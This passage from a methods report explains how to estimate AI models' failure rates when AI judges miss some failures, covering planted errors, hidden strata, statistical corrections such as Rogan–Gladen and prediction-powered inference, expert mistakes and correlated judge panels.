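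Outputs from the same prompt or task tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent outputs. Real samples will therefore often need to be larger than these figures suggest.

Specificity is easier to measure because acceptable outputs are plentiful. Detecting the difference between the false-positive rates of models H and K (1.7% and 6.6%) would require about 260 acceptable outputs from each. Crayton similarly estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% requires 292 acceptable responses per prompt.

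### Planting failures

If a stratum is too rare for random sampling, testers can create failures by planting a known error in an acceptable output. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this with AI agents that work with patients' records. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter automatic check, then altered copies of them to make 416 faulty runs, each with a single error. The eight types of error included acting on the wrong patient, changing a dose tenfold and skipping a required blood test. Fixed rules assigned each error a severity, but no clinician reviewed these ratings, and only 12 errors were at the highest level.

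Six judges then assessed the faulty and original runs separately. The main measure was the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their originals flagged. This is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. Given a general instruction and only the task and final answer, the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs. When an error left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty run no more often than its original. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they scored about 0.8 on these errors and flagged 6% to 8% of correct runs.

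*trajectory-judge* (2026), which also planted errors in agents' runs, shows that sensitivity can be very misleading without the original runs. One small judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, so it would have seemed almost perfect on the faulty runs alone.

Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request, to check that the judges were reacting to the errors and not just to signs of editing. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had almost no labeled conceptual errors in solutions with a correct final answer, so the researchers planted 60 of these, along with 60 one-digit slips. They counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and accepted the original one.

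Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into AI conference papers and tested whether automated reviewers noticed them. The best system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% when a similar criticism also counted.

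The planted contradictions may have been easier to detect partly because they read less naturally. Human raters checked 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit well with the sentences around them. But the withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, while the review systems were built for machine learning, and the 70% figure covers only the most important contradictions. We therefore can't attribute the difference in detection to planting alone.

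A set of planted failures can be unrepresentative even when each one looks real. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators mistook 84% of the AI-written faulty programs for students' work. But about two-thirds of the AI's bugs were of two types, faulty conditions and boundary errors. The students' mistakes were more varied, and 28% didn't fit any of the named types.

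Han argues that testers must measure a judge's miss rate on the model's own errors, because synthetic errors and other models' errors have a different distribution. This is clearly right for failure mixes, since testers choose the mix in a planted set. Planted failures are more useful for estimating sensitivity within a stratum, provided that they are about as hard to spot as real ones. Testers can check this by comparing the judge's sensitivity on planted and real failures from the same stratum, even if they have only a few real ones.

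### Strata that nobody named

The judge's sensitivity may also depend on a feature that nobody thought to record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in AI models that read X-rays, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model was built to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that the patients in many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

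In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model was therefore much better at finding patients who were already being treated than those who still needed treatment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. In the first, experts list and label the groups in advance. This showed that a hip-fracture model with a sensitivity of 98.1% caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures, but it misses any group the experts don't think of. In the second, experts read the model's mistakes and look for patterns, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook rare ones. With an AI judge, this means reading the failures it missed, which is another reason to label unflagged outputs.

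The third way is to have an algorithm group similar cases. On the chest X-rays, it produced one cluster with many errors, where 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, and one with few errors, where 84% did. On bone and joint X-rays, the clusters hardly differed in the features the researchers knew mattered.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because it usually relies on a model's internal representation of each case, and training encourages the model to ignore differences irrelevant to its task. If an AI judge ignores the feature that makes some failures hard to catch, clustering on the judge's representations may not reveal it. Representations from a different model might work better.

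Human feedback can guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which toxic-comment examples to ask an annotator about, so that it could learn to recognise a group from few labels. A few hundred labels were enough for groups with a distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians. Some groups based on readers' reactions, such as comments that made people sad, were still hard to recognise with nearly 1,000. The researchers had defined all the groups beforehand, so the experiment shows how efficiently the method learns a known group but does not test whether it would find a new one.

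A simpler check can show whether a stratum still mixes easy and hard failures. Han shows that two verdicts on each failure are enough to estimate how much the chance of a miss varies between failures. In the earlier example of a judge that misses 30% of failures, it would miss 9% of them twice if they were all equally hard. With the spread that Han assumes, it misses 15.3% twice. The correlation between the two verdicts is then:

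(share missed twice − share missed once²) ÷ [share missed once × (1 − share missed once)] = (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 = 0.30

A correlation near zero within a stratum means that its failures are about equally hard for that judge. A high correlation shows that they differ in difficulty, but it doesn't identify what makes some harder or show that one model has more of the hard ones. The check requires a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run. If the judge gives each failure the same verdict on every run, the correlation will be 1 in any stratum where it catches some failures and misses others.

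If testers search through many features, some will seem to affect the judge's sensitivity by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a way to filter these out. They look for features linked to a model's errors in one half of the data, randomly shuffling the features to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. They then check the remaining features on the other half, where the difference must go in the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

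In simulations where no real patterns existed, the first stage alone reported at least one pattern in 10% to 23% of runs, depending on the dataset. Adding the second check reduced this to between 3% and 9%. A standard correction for testing many features, followed by the same check, reduced it to under 2%.

These precautions make real patterns harder to confirm. With 115 to 160 examples split into two halves, a feature that raised the error rate by 10 points passed both stages in less than 4% of simulations. The method confirmed a difference 80% of the time only when it reached about 36 to 47 points, depending on the dataset. The same would apply to a search for hidden strata among a judge's missed failures. If testers search 150 labelled failures and find no new strata, the judge's sensitivity could still vary by 10 or 20 points with a feature they haven't noticed.

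## Correcting the comparison, and failures that no correction recovers

Testers can often recover two models' true failure rates even if a judge misses more of one model's failures than the other's. The three corrections in the table do this without assuming that the judge has the same overall sensitivity for every model.

| Correction | Expert labels needed for each new model | What must stay the same across models |
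|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen within strata | None | The judge's sensitivity and specificity in each stratum |
| Dividing by stratum sensitivity | Flagged outputs only | The judge's sensitivity in each stratum |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of all outputs | Nothing |

### Rogan–Gladen within strata

This correction, which Lee and colleagues suggested for future work, applies when testers know the stratum of every output before anyone judges it, as they do with prompt categories. It has three steps:

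1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each stratum from expert labels, which can come from other models' outputs.
2. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the new model's flagged rate in each stratum.
3. Multiply each corrected rate by the share of the model's outputs in that stratum, and add the results.

Models D and E from the earlier example each fail on 10% of outputs, but 80% of D's failures involve physical harm and 80% of E's involve harmful manipulation. Suppose half the prompts concern physical harm, the other half concern manipulation, and every failure falls in its prompt's category. With omni-moderation as the judge, J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.923 for physical harm and 0.313 for manipulation.

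| | D, physical harm | D, manipulation | E, physical harm | E, manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 15.5% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Corrected rate | 16% | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Each model's corrected rates average 10%, which is the true rate for both. Before correction, the flagged rates were 8.7% for D and 5.1% for E.

The correction magnifies errors in strata where the judge is weak. Dividing by 0.313 turns an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged rate for manipulation into an error of more than 3 points. Prompt categories may also be too coarse. If E's manipulative outputs are subtler than D's, the judge will catch a smaller share of them, and the correction will understate E's failures in that category.

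The judge's error rates can also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during training. Almost all the error rates in those studies came from fixed sets of outputs, but a checker's errors change as the model improves. Testers who apply a judge's old error rates to newer models face the same problem.

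### Dividing confirmed failures by sensitivity

Testers can't apply Rogan–Gladen to overt and subtle failures separately, because they don't know which outputs belong in those strata until an expert has read them. But experts can read the outputs the judge flagged, discard the false alarms and assign each confirmed failure to a stratum. Testers can then estimate the total number of failures in each stratum by dividing the number confirmed by the judge's sensitivity in that stratum.

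For models A and B, the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for overt failures and 0.40 for subtle ones.

| Per 100 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed overt failures | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Divided by 0.95 | 8 | 2 |
| Confirmed subtle failures | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Divided by 0.40 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated failures | 10 | 10 |

In effect, each subtle failure the judge catches counts as 2.5 failures, because the judge misses 1.5 for every one it catches. The judge's specificity doesn't matter, since the experts remove the false alarms, so the method is useful when one model produces many more near-misses than the other. The method also saves labelling, because experts would read only 102 of every 1,000 outputs from A and 69 of every 1,000 from B.

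Testers still have to estimate the sensitivities from a sample that includes unflagged outputs, and the estimates need to be fairly precise. If the 0.40 came from 92 subtle failures, its 95% interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.50. B's estimated failure rate would then range from 8.4% to 12.7%, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of failures flagged.

The method also assumes that the judge is source-neutral. The judge with a source preference in the earlier example caught 85% of B's overt failures and 30% of its subtle ones. Dividing by 0.95 and 0.40 would give B a failure rate of 7.8% instead of 10%.

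Experts who know that the judge flagged an output may also confirm flags that are wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested a similar problem in a randomised experiment on grading, in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that experts were significantly more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they believed it came from an AI system rather than a colleague. Testers can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged outputs and not telling the experts which are which.

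### Prediction-powered inference

For prediction-powered inference, experts label a random sample of each model's outputs, and testers use the sample to measure how far the judge's flagged rate is from the experts' failure rate:

estimated rate = judge's flagged rate + average of (expert label − judge's verdict) in the sample

A failure or a flag counts as 1, and anything else counts as 0, so each failure the judge misses adds 1 to the sum of the differences, each false alarm subtracts 1, and each agreement leaves the sum unchanged.

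In an average sample of 1,000 outputs from model B, the judge misses 49 failures and raises 18 false alarms. Correcting for these errors adds 3.1 points to the flagged rate of 6.9%, giving an estimated failure rate of 10.0%. For model A, the judge misses 16 failures and raises 18 false alarms, so the correction subtracts 0.2 points and the estimate is also 10.0%.

Chen and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, as long as the outputs to label are chosen at random. If testers deliberately sample more flagged outputs, they need the sampling weights described earlier. In the earlier sample from B's 5,000 outputs, experts found 90 false alarms, which count once each, and 49 missed failures, which count five times each. The weighted difference is (5 × 49) − 90 = 155 in 5,000, again +3.1 points.

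A variant called PPI++ lets testers decide how much to rely on the judge:

estimated rate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other outputs − flagged rate in the sample)

With λ = 0, this is just the experts' count, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the experts' labels. Suppose experts label 500 random outputs from each model and the judge alone labels another 5,000. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the best λ is 0.73 for A and 0.62 for B. The 95% margins of error, in percentage points, are:

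| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The spectrum effect no longer biases the comparison, but it makes the judge less useful for B. There may also be a limit on how much labelling a judge can save. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This would often be the case when frontier models judge each other.

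When testers know the stratum of every output, they can make better use of the human labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) corrects the judge separately in each stratum and adds up the results. This gave considerably narrower intervals than human labels alone or a single correction across all strata, especially when the judge's accuracy or the model's performance varied between strata.

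### The corrections on exam questions

Fiedler also tried PPI++ on the MMLU-Pro biology questions, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows the difference in points as estimated from the raw scores, the Rogan–Gladen corrections and PPI++, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates. Positive differences favour Gemma 3.

| | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
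|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

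PPI++ was the only method that ranked Gemma 3 ahead, and it did so with both judges. But its estimates were about three times too large. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but did not bring the estimates much closer to the truth.

The reason may be an unlucky sample. Fiedler randomly chose a third of the questions for labelling and measured true accuracy on the rest. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so if Gemma 3 happened to do especially well on those, the estimate would be too high. The estimates from both judges used the same labelled questions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

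Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. The engineering results suggest this isn't enough. Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a gap well beyond chance. But it also wrongly rejected fewer of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's, which partly offset the gap. The difference in J was only 0.10, with an interval that included zero.

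The shared correction still made the estimate worse. Gemma 3 was truly 1.2 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 9.3 points ahead and the shared correction put it 20.8 points ahead. PPI++ estimated a lead of 4.4 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +13.3. Testers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because two models can have similar values of J but very different error rates.

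These results don't show whether failure mix or writing style caused the gaps. Prediction-powered inference corrects for both, which is a strong reason to prefer it when testers can get labels for every model.

### Failures that the judge never flags

Suppose model B also has 5 failures per 100 outputs of a kind the judge never flags. Its true failure rate is then 15%, but the experts who read the flagged outputs still find 1.9 overt failures and 3.2 subtle ones. Dividing these counts by the judge's sensitivity still gives an estimate of 10%. The hidden failures add nothing to the counts, so weighting the counts cannot recover them.

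A stratum that the judge almost never flags is nearly as bad. If the judge catches 2% of such failures and a model has 50 of them, the judge has a 36% chance of catching none. If it catches one, the correction counts that failure as 50.

If the hidden failures have a stratum of their own, applying Rogan–Gladen within strata at least makes the problem visible, because J there will be zero or less and the formula will have no usable answer. Without separate strata, the formula can give a misleading answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or below whenever a check flags nothing, however many defects reviewers find. This happened in their batch of 100 conversations with the coffee brand's ordering agent.

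Running the judge again doesn't help either. Han shows that failures a judge always accepts put an upper limit on reliability, however many times it checks. In B's case, even if repeated checks removed every other failure and kept every acceptable output, 5 of the remaining 90 outputs would still be failures.

Only expert labels on unflagged outputs can reveal these failures. Prediction-powered inference includes such labels by design. In a random sample of 100 outputs from B, the judge would now miss 9.9 failures on average and raise 1.7 false alarms. Adding the difference of 8.2 points to the new flagged rate of 6.8% gives the correct failure rate of 15%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that another judge had flagged, so data like these can't provide this correction.

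A fairly small sample can show whether a large hidden stratum exists. If experts read 300 random unflagged outputs and find no failures of a new kind, such failures probably make up no more than about 1% of unflagged outputs. In B's case, the experts would expect to find about 16 such failures among the 300.

### When experts miss failures too

All three corrections assume the expert labels are correct. Suppose a model has 100 subtle failures and the judge flags 40 of them. Experts find only 70 of the 100, including 38 of the judge's 40. The judge's measured sensitivity is 38 ÷ 70, or 0.54, although its true sensitivity is 0.40. Dividing the 38 confirmed failures by 0.54 gives 70, so the correction recovers only the failures the experts found.

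If the experts had confirmed 28 of the 40 failures the judge reported, the answer would still be 70, because the number of confirmed failures cancels out: 28 ÷ (28 ÷ 70) = 70. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit because it replaces the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels.

If experts missed the same share of each model's failures, the ratio between the two models' failure rates would stay the same. But experts can have a spectrum effect too. If they find every overt failure and 70% of the subtle ones, a perfect correction of the judge would give A a failure rate of 9.4% and B a rate of 7.6%. B would seem to fail about a fifth less often than A, though their true rates are equal.

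There is good evidence that people miss subtle errors, even in careful work. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into a language that a computer can check. People had already reviewed the translations when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra audited them, and the audits revealed mistakes in 11.

OpenAI released eleven preprints on major mathematical problems after an internal review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

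Less experienced readers may miss more. *VArsity* (2025) describes an exercise in which 30 engineering students examined a ChatGPT o1 solution containing three errors. Eleven students found all three, and seven found none. This result is weak evidence of how often experienced engineers would miss the same errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason such errors are hard to see. Its human evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers and had difficulty detecting logical contradictions and subtle biases.

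If testers know how often experts miss failures, they can correct for that as well. In the example, dividing the 70 failures the experts found by their sensitivity of 0.70 gives the true total of 100. To measure that sensitivity, testers need something better than the experts' labels, such as planted failures or a proof checker.

Correcting the judge's sensitivity is harder. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula that works only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the experts' mistakes, given the true label. They aren't independent in the example, because the experts found 38 of the 40 failures that the judge caught but only 32 of the 60 that it missed. The formula would still put the judge's sensitivity at 0.54. Testers who reused that figure for a new model would underestimate its subtle failures, even if a flawless expert confirmed the flags.

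### Why more judges don't fill the gap

An obvious response is to add judges from other companies, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a hypothetical panel with the same error rates but independent errors. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall on any dataset.

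Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

With an average correlation of 0.39, nine judges have about 2.2 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would have only 2.6. Some of the shared errors may not be real mistakes, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But grouping the items by level of human disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall.

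Newer judges are more accurate but seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the three judges were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

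On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was slightly less accurate (68%) than the average judge (71%). Adding other frontier models and five small open models raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71%, but the same change lowered it from 93% to 92% on RewardBench. The small judges made different mistakes from the frontier judges, but also many more.

These tests measured choices between labels or responses, so they don't give the share of one model's failures that a whole panel misses. They do suggest that testers can't safely estimate that share from how much the judges overlap. If two judges' mistakes were independent, the total number of failures could be estimated as:

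total failures = failures caught by the first × failures caught by the second ÷ failures caught by both

Suppose two judges each catch 40 of 100 subtle failures. If their mistakes were independent, they would both catch 16 of the same failures on average, and the formula would give the correct total of 100. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, they would both catch 28, and the formula would give 57. The estimate falls further below the true total as the judges share more blind spots.

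*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra ran twelve separate checks on the draft without finding an error. OSVerify, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places and suggested fixes. This is a single case, but it shows that strong models can all miss the same error, and that a different way of checking may help more than another judge.

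Panels are still useful if testers don't rely on them alone. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges' verdicts with random human checks. In simulations, the researchers raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and separately made every judge unreliable on the same 8% of items. In both cases the method's intervals remained valid, and it needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. The intervals were valid because of the random checks, and the judges' accuracy affected only how many were needed.
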